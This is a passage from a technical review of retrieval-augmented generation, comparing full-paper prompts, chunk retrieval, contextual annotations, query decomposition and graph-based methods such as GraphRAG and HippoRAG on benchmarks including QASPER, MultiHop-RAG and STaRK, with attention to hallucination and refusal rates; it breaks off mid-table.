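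QASPER's questions assume that the reader already has the paper, so the team added a short cue to identify it, either an opening phrase such as "In Smith et al." or two or three words of the title. GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The model received the retrieved paragraphs either as a flat list or grouped by paper under the title and abstract, and the table gives the better of the two scores. The table covers the 38 questions that the papers answer. The refusal rates for retrieval come from the flat list.

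| Model | Score, full papers | Score, best retrieval | Refused, full papers | Refused, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.553 | 15.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.539 | 13.2% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.566 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 18.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.539 | 15.8% | 39.5% |

Every model scored higher with the full papers, by 0.05 to 0.13 points. With 38 questions, a lead of 0.13 is about five more correct answers. For three open models tested on 150 answerable questions, the lead was 0.07 to 0.24.

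Much of this lead comes from refusals. When the search misses the needed paragraph, the model receives only text from the wrong papers or sections and responds that the question is unanswerable. The user gets no answer even though the documents contain one, and a count of hallucinations would not include this failure.

Full papers led to more right answers than retrieval, but it is not clear that they led to fewer wrong ones. A refusal scores zero on these questions, so subtracting the refusal rate and the score from 1 gives the loss from wrong or partly wrong answers. For GPT-5, this loss was 1 − 0.158 − 0.605 = 0.24 with the full papers and 1 − 0.316 − 0.500 = 0.18 with the flat list of three paragraphs. The loss was also smaller with retrieval for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but larger for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. For GLM-5.2, on the larger sample, it was 0.20 with full papers and 0.19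 with retrieval.

The sample also had 12 questions that the papers do not answer, and full text did worse on these. The models refused only 17 to 50% of them with all eleven papers in the prompt, against 42 to 83% with the flat list. This is a small sample, but two of the three open models had similar results on 50 such questions. Given a lot of related text, a model finds something to build an answer from. Averaged over all 50 questions, the two methods look roughly tied, because refusing after a failed search is correct when no answer exists.

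Much of the trouble with the search comes from splitting the papers into paragraphs. "In Smith et al., which evaluation metrics did the authors use?" identifies one paper, but the paragraph that lists the metrics almost never contains the name Smith. Each of the other ten papers probably has a similar paragraph about metrics, and the embeddings of these paragraphs are much alike. A model that reads the full papers can tell which paper each paragraph belongs to. When the team searched all 281 papers in this part of QASPER, the top ten paragraphs held all the evidence for 48% of the questions. With longer cues that described the paper's subject, the figure was 60%.

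### When both facts are in the prompt

To test models without a search step that could fail, Banerjee and colleagues extended NoLiMa, a test that hides a sentence about a vegan in long book excerpts and asks who cannot eat Brandade. They added a second sentence stating that Brandade contains salted cod, so the model no longer had to know this already. A complete answer cites both sentences.

GPT-5 cited the sentence about the vegan in 95.1% of cases and the one about the dish in 98.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o cited the first in 71.3% of cases and the second in only 20.9%, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 64.6% and 21.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the dish more often than the vegan, at 88.4% against 54.9%. Models with a low rate for the dish did not necessarily miss the sentence. They may have left out the citation because their training data already covered what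 Brandade is. Either way, someone checking the answer has no source for that step.

A variation of the test distinguishes these cases by making the added sentence false, such as "falafel contains minced lamb." The instructions tell the model to rely only on the supplied text, so the faithful answer is that the vegan cannot eat it, although real falafel is made of chickpeas. Averaged over the models, the share of expected answers fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share with complete citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash declined least, while Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points. Some models evidently drew on what they had learned in training, despite the instruction.

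Requiring citations can change a model's answers. On inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points when they had to cite the lines they used. GPT-4o did worse with citations, and at 200,000 characters its accuracy on the harder questions fell from 87.5% to 43.75%. Asking for three sentences of reasoning helped more reliably, raising accuracy on the harder questions by an average of 27 points over the citation prompt.

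### Adding the document back to the chunk

Banerjee and colleagues tested the commercial models on samples of 50 questions. Their retriever was very basic, with one embedding model, fixed-size or single-paragraph chunks, and no keyword search or reranker. A better search might therefore close the gap, and several proposed improvements have published results.

One remedy is to restore the context that chunking removed. Anthropic gives the example of a line from a financial filing, "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter." The line doesn't identify the company or the quarter, so a search for ACME's growth in the second quarter of 2023 can easily miss it. Contextual Retrieval puts a note of 50 to 100 tokens in front of such a chunk to identify both. Across several kinds of documents, this reduced the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 chunks from 5.7% to 3.7%.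 The share fell to 2.9% when keyword search also used the annotated chunks, and adding a reranker reduced it to 1.9%. The notes cost $1.02 per million tokens of documents, which would be little more than a dollar for the 609 articles.

If a search missed each fact independently at those rates, a three-fact question would get all its evidence 84% of the time with the plain method and 94% with all the improvements. But these questions were much easier than MultiHop-RAG's. The plain search missed only 5.7% here, while on MultiHop-RAG about half the facts were missing from its top ten results. Anthropic also sells the model that writes the notes.

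Banerjee and colleagues tried a simpler version, embedding each paragraph together with its paper's title. In a search of all 281 papers with 200 questions, the share of questions with all the needed facts in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Scores on answerable questions rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for four of the five models and by 0.03 for the weakest, Nemotron, and refusals fell by 5 to 8 points. Adding author names might have increased the gain, since about half the questions identified their paper only by its author. Retrieval still scored 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than giving the models the full text of eleven papers, but this comparison again favours full text because the right paper was always among the eleven.

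Later tests by others confirm that such context helps, though the gains are smaller under stricter conditions. Any text in front of a chunk changes its embedding, so Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, also tested headings taken from other documents, a placebo that most such studies lack. They searched more than 1,500 QASPER papers and scored how much of the evidence appeared near the top of the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

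| How the text was cut and labelled | Score on QASPER papers |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size chunks | 0.098 |
| Fixed-size chunks with notes written by a model | 0.114 |
| Chunks cut at section boundaries | 0.117 |
| Section chunks with headings from other papers | 0.109 |
| Section chunks with their own headings | 0.125 |

The notes helped, but splitting the text where sections end did slightly better and needed no note for each chunk. Wrong headings made results worse, so the benefit comes from what the heading contains. All the differences are small, and the study did not measure answers. It used the questions as QASPER's readers wrote them, which probably explains why headings helped so little here and titles helped so much for Banerjee and colleagues. A title in the chunk is most useful when the question mentions it.

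The notes also help the reranker, which otherwise scores each paragraph without context. In *ConTra*, Hou and Chen (2026) had a small model write notes for a benchmark made up mainly of chunks that are hard to interpret alone. The share of relevant chunks in the top 15 rose from 76.9% to 84.8%. The quality of the final ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.648 to about 0.69 when only the search or only the reranker used the notes, and to 0.759 when both did. In *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for the ATLAS physics experiment, adding such notes improved search more than retraining the embedding model on the experiment's own documents.

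None of this connects facts in different documents. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a note added to a chunk describes the chunk's place in its own document. When a topic is spread over several documents, retrieval therefore still returns separate fragments, although each is better labelled.

### Keywords, rerankers and several searches

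Adding keyword search to embedding search helped in Anthropic's tests, but keyword search alone does not solve the several-facts problem. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many chunks a search must return to include both NoLiMa sentences for every question. In a text of a million characters, embedding search needed 920 of 5,671 chunks, and BM25, a keyword search method, needed 1,061. A reranker cut the number to 149. When a question needed only one fact, the reranker always put it first.

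Those are worst-case figures because they depend on the hardest question, and NoLiMa's wording deliberately makes keyword search difficult. The reranker's result is still encouraging, and it helped with more than finding the text. When the team gave models the same chunks in the reranker's order instead of the embedding order, accuracy improved in 15 of 20 comparisons and fell in two, though each comparison had only eight questions.

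A system can also split a question with several parts into several searches. Ammann and colleagues give the example of whether Mars or Venus has more moons, for which a search engine may return a general article about the solar system. Their system has a language model write up to five simpler questions, such as how many moons Mars has. It searches for each of these and the original question, then merges and reranks the results. On MultiHop-RAG, any-fact coverage in the top ten results rose from 78.1% to 87.2%.

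Ammann and colleagues did not report all-facts coverage. Under the independence formula, their gain would raise it from 28% to 41% for two facts and from 6% to 12% for three. The real gain could be larger, since the extra searches target facts that the original question tends to miss. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly right answers rose from 25.4% to 28.1%, but the share of questions with exactly the right supporting facts fell from 18.4% to 17.9%. Retrieval time rose from 0.03 to 18.9 seconds per question, most of it spent writing the simpler questions. A faster model would shorten that, and many current assistants take longer to reason about a hard question.

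Splitting a question in advance fails when one fact is needed to look for the next, as in "What is the capital of the country where Einstein was born?" *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the system searches for the first part, takes the missing name from the result and puts it into the next search. In *DeFT-RAG* (2026), the model writes one sub-question at a time and names every entity in it, so the system can search for each sub-question on its own. The system also stores the answers. Across 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, another test of chained facts, 23.1% of the sub-questions were repeats, and reusing their answers reduced model calls by 12.9% without lowering accuracy.

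Searching in rounds raises the chance of finding each fact, but every round must succeed, so the chances multiply. If three rounds each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed for about 73% of questions. A wrong name in the first round also misdirects the later searches. Each round adds model calls and tokens, and the cost grows quickly when the model decides how often to search.

Garg and Andreopoulos combined several of these ideas on a subset of the MultiHop-RAG articles. Their system first looks for a path through a knowledge graph built from the articles, and if it finds none, it merges keyword and embedding results. It answered 55.8% of 200 questions exactly right, compared with 51.5% for embedding search alone, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The difference is about nine questions, which could be chance. Summarising each article first and splitting it where the topic changes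 made a larger difference, raising exactly right answers from 39.2% to 54.9%.

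## Retrieval through a graph of entities: Microsoft's GraphRAG and its tests

Several rounds of searching can find facts that lie in different documents, but each search still returns separate passages, and the model has to work out how they connect. A knowledge graph stores the connections. Alsayyed and colleagues could use Wikidata, which people had already built, but few organisations have a graph of their own documents. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) presented Microsoft's GraphRAG in *From Local to Global*. It uses a language model to build the graph from the text, and they designed it for questions about a whole collection, such as its main themes. A top-k search handles these questions badly because no small set of passages contains the answer.

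### Three sentences become a graph

Suppose an engineering firm's files contain these three sentences, each in a different document:

- Staff list: "Rosa Lind manages the Leeds workshop."
- Equipment register: "The Leeds workshop uses a K2 robot arm."
- Safety notice: "Kestrel, which makes the K2, has recalled its brake, except on arms built after 2024."

GraphRAG cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model reads each chunk and lists its entities with a short description of each. The model then lists the pairs of entities that are clearly related and describes each relation. From the three sentences it should get five entities (Lind, the Leeds workshop, the K2, Kestrel and the K2 brake) and five relations:

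- Lind manages the workshop.
- The workshop uses the K2.
- Kestrel makes the K2.
- Kestrel recalled the brake.
- The brake is part of the K2.

Language models miss more entities when extracting them from longer chunks of text. On a sample of HotpotQA, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references from 600-token chunks as from 2,400-token ones. GraphRAG therefore asks the model whether it missed any entities and, if so, has it extract again.

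The next step merges duplicates. If 20 documents mention Kestrel, the graph gets one Kestrel entity, and a model condenses the 20 descriptions into one. Repeated relations become a single link with a weight equal to the number of repeats. In Edge and colleagues' tests, only identically spelled names counted as the same entity.

GraphRAG then divides the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It uses an algorithm called Leiden, which looks for a division with high modularity:

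$$Q=\sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number of links inside community $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of the link counts of its entities. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The second is the share expected there if the links were random but every entity kept the same number of links.

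The example has five links. Suppose Lind and the workshop form one community, and the K2, Kestrel and the brake form another. The first has one internal link and a $d_c$ of 3, and the second has three internal links and a $d_c$ of 7. The modularity is (1/5 − 0.3²) + (3/5 − 0.7²) = 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22. Moving the K2 into the first community lowers it to 0.08, and putting all five entities in a single community lowers it to 0, so the algorithm keeps the first division. In a large graph, it then divides each community again until none can be split further, which gives a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones.

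Finally, a model writes a report on each community from the descriptions of its entities and relations, starting with the best-connected. Reports on large communities draw on those for the smaller communities inside them. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.

GraphRAG can answer a question in two ways. Local search finds the entities that best match the question and collects their descriptions and relations, along with the reports on their communities. For "Which workshops does the K2 recall affect?", it would start at the K2 and find the workshop, the maker and the brake, each one link away, even though the facts come from two documents.

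Global search handles questions such as "What are the main safety risks at our sites?" It shuffles all the reports at one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches. A model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards answers that score 0 and puts the best of the rest into a final prompt, from which the model writes the final answer. That prompt contains none of the original sentences. Before the final answer, a model may have rewritten the facts in the safety notice four times: as a description, a merged description, a report and a partial answer.

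### LightRAG and HippoRAG

Other designs keep the graph but drop the community reports. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared 12 such methods on equal terms in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* by breaking each one down into its search steps and rebuilding it.

LightRAG combines a graph with embedding search. A model extracts specific keywords, such as "K2 brake", and general ones, such as "equipment safety", from the question. The system compares the specific keywords with the embeddings of entities and collects the relations of the entities it finds. It compares the general keywords with the embeddings of relations and collects the entities that those relations connect. In both cases it adds the passages that the relations came from, so the model gets original text along with the graph's descriptions.

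HippoRAG uses the graph only to choose passages. It finds the entities in the question, matches each to the most similar entity in the graph, and spreads relevance outward with personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google devised for ranking web pages. One can picture a walker who starts at the question's entities. At every step the walker either follows a random link or jumps back to the start, and an entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

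$$p=(1-\alpha)\,s+\alpha\,W p$$

The vector $p$ holds the scores, $s$ gives the starting weights, $W$ splits each entity's score equally among its neighbours, and $\alpha$ is the chance of following a link. For the question "Who should hear about the K2 brake recall?", with all the starting weight on the brake and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the brake scores 0.58, the K2 0.20, Kestrel 0.18, the workshop 0.04 and Lind 0.01.

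HippoRAG then scores each relation by adding the scores at its two ends, and scores each passage by adding the scores of the relations it contains. The safety notice gets 1.91, the equipment register 0.24 and the staff list 0.05. The staff list shares almost no wording with the question, but it still ranks above every document with no path to the brake. However, its score is low enough that a dozen notices about other K2 parts could push it out of the top ten.

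### The argument for a graph and its weak premise

The argument that a graph limits hallucination is that its explicit links put scattered facts next to each other, so the model does not have to guess how they connect, and let a reader trace an answer to its sources. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that graphs are explicit, structured and easy to update. Edge and colleagues warn that ordinary RAG may answer a broad question by presenting a few retrieved facts as if they summed up the whole collection.

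That argument works best for a graph that people have checked. In these systems, a language model builds the graph, and it can invent or omit things there as it can in any other text. Edge and colleagues describe the extraction as a kind of summarization and acknowledge that it may produce relations and claims that the source does not explicitly state.

Microsoft's own illustration of extraction includes a relation that the source passage doesn't fully support. In the passage, Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016, and NeoChip's shares have just had their first week of trading. The sample extraction has Quantum Systems owning NeoChip "from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded". That may be true, but the passage gives no end date for the ownership, and a parent company can keep most of a subsidiary's shares after a listing. Once the relation is in the graph, the model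 can repeat it faithfully and cite the passage.

Omissions may be harder to notice. The third sentence of the workshop example exempts arms built after 2024. If the extracted relation is only "Kestrel recalled the K2 brake", the firm may take a safe arm out of service, even though every answer drawn from the graph will be faithful to it. A lost "not" or date would do similar damage. Unlike global search, HippoRAG has some protection because the model reads the original notice, so a poor extraction may hide a passage but can't change its wording.

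Merging by name can also break the chain. If the staff list has "Leeds workshop" and the equipment register has "Leeds site", the graph contains two entities with no link between them, and no path leads from the recall to Lind. Edge and colleagues consider GraphRAG resilient to duplicates because duplicates usually end up in the same community, but that holds only when they share neighbours, which these two do not.

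Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, measured one of these losses in a simpler graph method that retrieves only triples (statements of the form entity, relation, entity). The graph contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, retrieving triples alone scored 28.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 68.2% for ordinary RAG. Adding the source text of each triple raised the score to 53.9%. The 65.8% and 65.5% figures cover only entities, so they don't show how often the conditions and dates attached to a relation disappear.

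The choice of extraction model matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues ran HippoRAG and plain RAG on MultiHop-RAG's news questions with four models, each of which did both the extraction and the answering.

| Model | Plain RAG | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.3% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.3% | 67.7% |

The same design gained eight points with GPT-4o mini and lost eight with another model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate extraction. They also found that methods that discard the original passages and supply only graph elements do poorly on most question sets.

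Graphs are also hard to keep current. Building one takes far more model calls than embedding the same text, and Wang, Hu and colleagues report that most systems rebuild the whole graph after even a minor change to the documents.

### Preferred answers and invented ones

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on about a million tokens of podcast transcripts and on the MultiHop-RAG news articles. A language model wrote 125 broad questions for each collection, and another compared pairs of answers. It rated answers from methods that read the whole collection as more comprehensive than ordinary RAG's in 72 to 83% of comparisons, and as more diverse in 62 to 82%. Ordinary RAG gave more direct answers.

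One of the winning methods used no graph and ran the global procedure over the original text instead of the community reports. Answers from the reports beat its answers only narrowly on comprehensiveness, with win rates of up to 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news. The graph had a clearer advantage in token use, since the broadest reports took over 97% fewer tokens per question than the full text.

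These tests don't measure hallucination. To check the judge, Edge and colleagues counted factual claims and found 31 to 34 per answer for the whole-collection methods, against 25 to 27 for ordinary RAG. But the count includes invented claims as well as true ones. They acknowledge that comparing fabrication rates would strengthen their analysis.

Han and colleagues showed that such preferences can depend on the order of the answers. They asked GPT-4o whether a meeting summary from GraphRAG's local search or one from ordinary RAG was more comprehensive. It chose GraphRAG's in 97% of cases with the summaries in one order and in 12% with the order reversed. The order had less effect on a newer judge, GPT-5.4. When results were averaged over the two orders, both judges found ordinary RAG more comprehensive than global search and global search more diverse. Han and colleagues used questions about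 particular people and events, whereas GraphRAG's designers had tested broad ones.

The same study also tests more directly whether a model invents answers. MultiHop-RAG has 301 questions that the articles do not answer, and the correct response to these is that the information is insufficient. The table shows the percentage of them that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly.

| Text supplied | All questions | Questions about time order | Unanswerable questions |
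|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, 10 chunks | 65.8 | 25.7 | 91.4 |
| Ordinary RAG, as many tokens as local search | 71.0 | 43.7 | 88.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 71.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search, graph built by GPT-4o | 75.1 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 65.7 | 59.2 | 14.0 |

Global search got only 42 of the 301 unanswerable questions right, presumably because the model built answers from related reports, as models did with the full research papers. Han and colleagues call this a tendency to hallucinate. Global search did best of all on questions about which event came first, so a single average would hide both results.

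Local search scored higher than ordinary RAG overall, but its prompts carried 9,770 tokens of retrieved text against 3,631. When ordinary RAG retrieved a similar amount (second row of the table), the overall difference nearly vanished, though local search kept a lead of about five points on time order. A better graph, built by GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, raised the overall score by four points but lowered the score on unanswerable questions by almost eight. More links between facts seem to help the model answer, but also to make it more likely to answer when it shouldn't.

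Han and colleagues' retrieval figures also show that supplying a fact does not ensure a correct answer. On HotpotQA, the texts from global search and ordinary RAG each contained the correct answer's wording for 88.6% of questions, but with the 70B model, ordinary RAG scored 63.9% and global search 47.0%. Some of the wording matches may be accidental, because a long report can contain a name without connecting it to the question, but the gap in scores is wide.

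### Three figures and their sources

*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) opens by citing two earlier studies. It reports that Han and colleagues found GraphRAG 13.4% less accurate than ordinary RAG on Natural Questions, and that Zhou and colleagues found a 4.5% gain on HotpotQA at 2.3 times the latency.

The first figure matches the 13.4-point difference in precision between ordinary RAG (74.55%) and global search (61.15%) with Llama 3.1 70B. Precision measures how much of an answer matches the reference. Global search is the search mode least suited to looking up single facts. Local search scored 71.27%, only 3.3 points below ordinary RAG.

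The 4.5% is the gap on HotpotQA between plain RAG, which reached 50.8% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, and RAPTOR, which reached 55.3%. RAPTOR groups similar passages, has a model summarize each group, and repeats this to form a tree. Zhou and colleagues classify the tree as a graph, but it contains no entities or relations. None of the entity-based methods that finished the test beat plain RAG's accuracy. The closest, HippoRAG, reached 50.3%.

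How much slower graph retrieval was than plain RAG depended on the method. On the MultiHop-RAG questions, plain RAG took 2.35 seconds, GraphRAG's local search took 2.98 seconds (1.3 times as long), and a method that has a model choose each step through the graph took 69.74 seconds (30 times as long).

### Four levels of difficulty

Xiang and colleagues argue that existing tests favour ordinary RAG because their questions need only a few separate facts and their texts contain few connections. Their own test, GraphRAG-Bench, has four levels:

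- Fact lookup, such as which region of France Mont St. Michel is in.
- Complex reasoning, which links several facts, such as how one character's agreement with another relates to opinions of England's rulers.
- Summarizing, such as what role a Cornish boatman plays for visitors exploring the region.
- Creative writing, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

The questions are based on cancer-treatment guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which have a tight structure linking symptoms, drugs and outcomes, and on novels from before the twentieth century, chosen partly because models are less likely to have memorised them. GPT-4o mini answered the questions using seven graph-based methods, and using ordinary RAG with and without a reranker. The accuracy score combines factual agreement with the reference answer and similarity of meaning. The table shows the better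 of the two ordinary versions and the best of the seven graph-based methods.

| Level | Novels, ordinary RAG | Novels, best graph method | Medical, ordinary RAG | Medical, best graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 60.9 | 60.1 (HippoRAG2) | 64.7 | 66.3 (HippoRAG2) |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 (HippoRAG2) | 58.6 | 62.0 (HippoRAG2) |
| Summarizing | 51.3 | 64.4 (GraphRAG) | 65.8 | 67.9 (Fast-GraphRAG) |
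| Creative writing | 41.5 | 48.3 (HippoRAG2) | 60.6 | 68.1 (HippoRAG2) |

Graph methods and ordinary RAG are about level on fact lookup, and the best graph method leads on all the harder tasks. The comparison somewhat favors graphs, because the best of seven methods will usually beat the better of two even if all are equally good. But HippoRAG2, a later version of HippoRAG, scored highest in five of the eight comparisons and was close behind in two others, which is hard to attribute to luck. Microsoft's GraphRAG was the best at summarizing novels but scored 7 to 26 points below ordinary RAG at every level of difficulty on the medical text. So some graph methods help with complex questions, but not all do.

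Retrieval results on the novels favour graphs more strongly. For complex reasoning, HippoRAG found 87.9% of the needed evidence, compared with 64.5% for ordinary RAG with a reranker, but its answers were less accurate (38.5 against 42.9). HippoRAG2 found less evidence (69.8%) but scored 53.4 for accuracy. Irrelevant text may explain the difference, since HippoRAG2's retrieved text scored 85.8 for relevance and HippoRAG's scored 58.8. On the medical text, ordinary RAG found slightly more of the evidence than HippoRAG at the first three levels, but for creative writing HippoRAG found 81.7% against 45.2%.

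Xiang and colleagues report faithfulness only for creative writing. On the novels, HippoRAG scored highest at 71.5, just ahead of RAPTOR at 70.9, although the paper's text names RAPTOR as the winner. Ordinary RAG scored 49.2. On the medical text, LightRAG scored 78.8, ordinary RAG 36.7 and Microsoft's GraphRAG 32.7.

These gaps are large, but they don't establish that a graph makes answers more accurate. Many of these methods supply text that includes descriptions and relations written by a model, so an answer that repeats an extraction error counts as faithful. Prompt lengths also differed. Ordinary RAG supplied under 1,000 tokens, while LightRAG supplied around 10,000 according to the paper's text and 100,000 according to its table. A longer prompt is more likely to contain support for any given claim. Retelling material as a newspaper article also encourages adding details, so it is an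 odd test of how much a model makes up.

### When the right relation is in the prompt

Even when a graph search works perfectly, the model may not use what it receives. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied that step separately. They asked questions about films that a single triple, such as "Conspiracy, release year, 2001", could answer. Each prompt held up to 20 triples, always including the right one. The team examined the internal workings of Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, while it answered.

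Their first measure, the path reliance degree, records how much attention the model pays to the triples that connect the question to the answer, compared with everything else in the prompt:

$$\text{PRD}=\frac{1}{LH|A|}\sum_{l,h,i}\left(\alpha_{l,h,i,S}-\alpha_{l,h,i,\bar S}\right)$$

$L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and attention heads in the model, and $A$ is the set of answer tokens. For each combination, $\alpha_S$ is the share of attention on the connecting triples and $\alpha_{\bar S}$ the share on the rest. The second measure, the semantic alignment score, compares the model's internal representation $h_t$ of each answer token with the representations $g_i$ of the relevant triples and keeps the closest match:

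$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\cos(h_t,g_i)$$

A high score suggests that the model is using the supplied facts rather than its training. Li and colleagues split 5,000 answers at the median of each measure and counted the wrong answers in each group.

| | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| High path reliance | 9.5% wrong | 10.9% wrong |
| Low path reliance | 5.0% wrong | 22.2% wrong |

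The model made more errors when alignment was low, especially when it also spread its attention widely. The role of path reliance is less clear. When the model concentrated on the connecting triples, it made more errors if alignment was high and fewer if alignment was low. Overall, path reliance differed little between right and wrong answers. It is also hard to see why attending to a connecting triple should count as "over-reliance", since one triple contains the whole answer in this test.

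The study counts any answer that differs too much from the reference as a hallucination, so its count may include incomplete answers. Its error rates are still useful because retrieval cannot have caused the errors. The model had the needed fact in a short list and still got up to a fifth of the answers wrong in the worst group. A current model would presumably make far fewer such mistakes on one-step questions, but a graph is unlikely to eliminate them.

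Li and colleagues also trained a detector to flag wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.85 for Qwen2.5 7B. Using only the two internal measures, it scored 0.66 and 0.67. About half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from surface features, such as the answer's length and number of commas, which may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

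A graph can also be used to check answers from ordinary RAG, though one attempt shows how this can mislead. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) linked each sentence of an answer to the retrieved passages with similar embeddings, expecting hallucinated answers to have fewer links. On average, they had slightly fewer for three Llama 2 models but more for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. When GPT-4 was asked how to clean under a laptop's keys without removing them, its hallucinated answer got the highest possible score because its wording closely followed the passages.

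## Nine pipelines on one biomedical knowledge base: what added complexity costs and buys

Every addition to basic RAG, whether a reranker, a graph or a second round of searching, costs money and gives a team more to maintain. The gains are hard to compare because most tests used different questions and models. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) ran nine pipelines on the same questions with the same model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the team works at Amazon Web Services, which sells the databases and search tools they used.

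### The same questions, nine ways

The knowledge base, STaRK-Prime, has text documents describing about 129,000 entities, such as genes, drugs and diseases. It also has 8.1 million relations from an existing medical knowledge graph. The text alone comes to about 32 million tokens, far too much for a single prompt. A typical question asks for a gene that helps with transport inside the cell, is located in a particular part of the chromosome and takes part in a named immune pathway.

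For each question, the model wrote an answer and listed the entities it relied on, most relevant first. The table shows how often the first entity was right. The benchmark, *STaRK* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), has 109 human-written questions for this domain, and plain RAG's score of 0.6147 matches 67 out of 109. One question therefore moves a score by almost one percentage point.

| Pipeline | Right entity first | Questions, of 109 | Tokens per question |
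|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG over entity descriptions | 61% | 67 | not reported |
| Plain RAG, each description followed by a list of the entity's direct relations | 70% | 76 | not reported |
| Curated graph only | 14% | 15 | not reported |
| Search plus a graph that software built from the descriptions | 56% | 61 | not reported |
| Search plus the curated graph | 64% | 70 | 49,000 |
| Fixed sequence: rewrite the question, search, rerank | 62% | 68 | not reported |
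| Agent that can use those three steps as tools | 65% | 71 | not reported |
| Agent with one search tool | 69% | 75 | 237,000 |
| Agent with a search tool and the curated graph | 61% | 66 | 466,000 |

The best result came from one of the simplest changes, which was adding related facts to the documents. For the gene RDH5, for example, the team added a few lines naming the drugs that target it, the eye diseases associated with it and the pathways it belongs to. The system then searched these longer documents in the ordinary way, without a graph database. The equivalent in the staff handbook would be a line under section 4.2 that reads "See also 4.6, part-time staff". If a model received only the carry-over rule, its prompt would then at least indicate that another rule might apply.

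This remedy depends on someone having already recorded the relations, as the makers of the medical graph had. When software had to extract them from the descriptions, the pipeline scored six questions lower than plain RAG, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the extracted graph.

The low score for the graph on its own is weak evidence about graphs in general. The pipeline picked out the entity names in the question, then followed links up to two steps from each, with a limit of 100 paths. Wu and colleagues give an average of 125 links per entity, so there are roughly 125 × 125, or nearly 16,000, two-step paths from each one. The limit allowed less than 1% of them. The pipeline also relied on names, and some questions describe a thing without naming it, as when a person with swollen gums asks what disease it might be.

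Many of the other differences are too small to trust. The relation lists beat plain RAG by nine questions. By McNemar's test, that lead would be statistically significant only if the two pipelines differed in correctness on at most 21 questions, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many there were. The search-plus-graph pipeline scored between 61% and 65% depending on the path limit and the number of entities explored, a range that covers most of the gaps in the middle of the table.

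### Why agents read so much

The agent with one search tool came within one question of the best score. It could reword its query, judge the results and search again, and it averaged 4.2 searches per question. With the curated graph as a second tool, it got nine fewer questions right and used twice as many tokens. Extended reasoning did not help either, and the agent scored 63% with it switched on.

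An agent's token use grows faster than the number of searches because the model rereads the whole history at every step. If each search returns $r$ tokens, then after $n$ searches the model has read

$$r\,(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{r\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of search results. Three searches cost $6r$ and five cost $15r$. In the study the rise was steeper still, with about 36,000 tokens for a session of three searches and 250,000 for one of five.

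The agent read 237,000 tokens per question, almost as many as the three machine manuals contain. Caching lowers the cost because the agent's history grows only at its end. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the formula suggests that caching would roughly halve the input cost of an average question, from about 47 cents to 24. The cached manuals cost 2.5 cents per question on the same model.

The context window is also a limit. On a question about why prostate cancer cases rise in California's farming areas, the agent searched 13 times, and the accumulated results repeatedly overflowed the context window. It then narrowed its searches and returned what little it had found. In their commentary, Chen and colleagues credit this run with "maintaining high accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with their description of the results as incomplete.

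The team tried to make two of the pipelines more efficient. For the search-plus-graph pipeline, they wrote each pair of entities once with all its relations, instead of repeating both names for every relation. This cut the tokens by 53%, from 49,100 to 23,000, with one fewer question answered correctly. For the agent, they removed repeated documents from the history and tried two ways of getting more out of each step, but the results were not as good.

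| One-tool agent | Right entities that reached the model | Right entities in the answer | Right entity first | Tokens per question |
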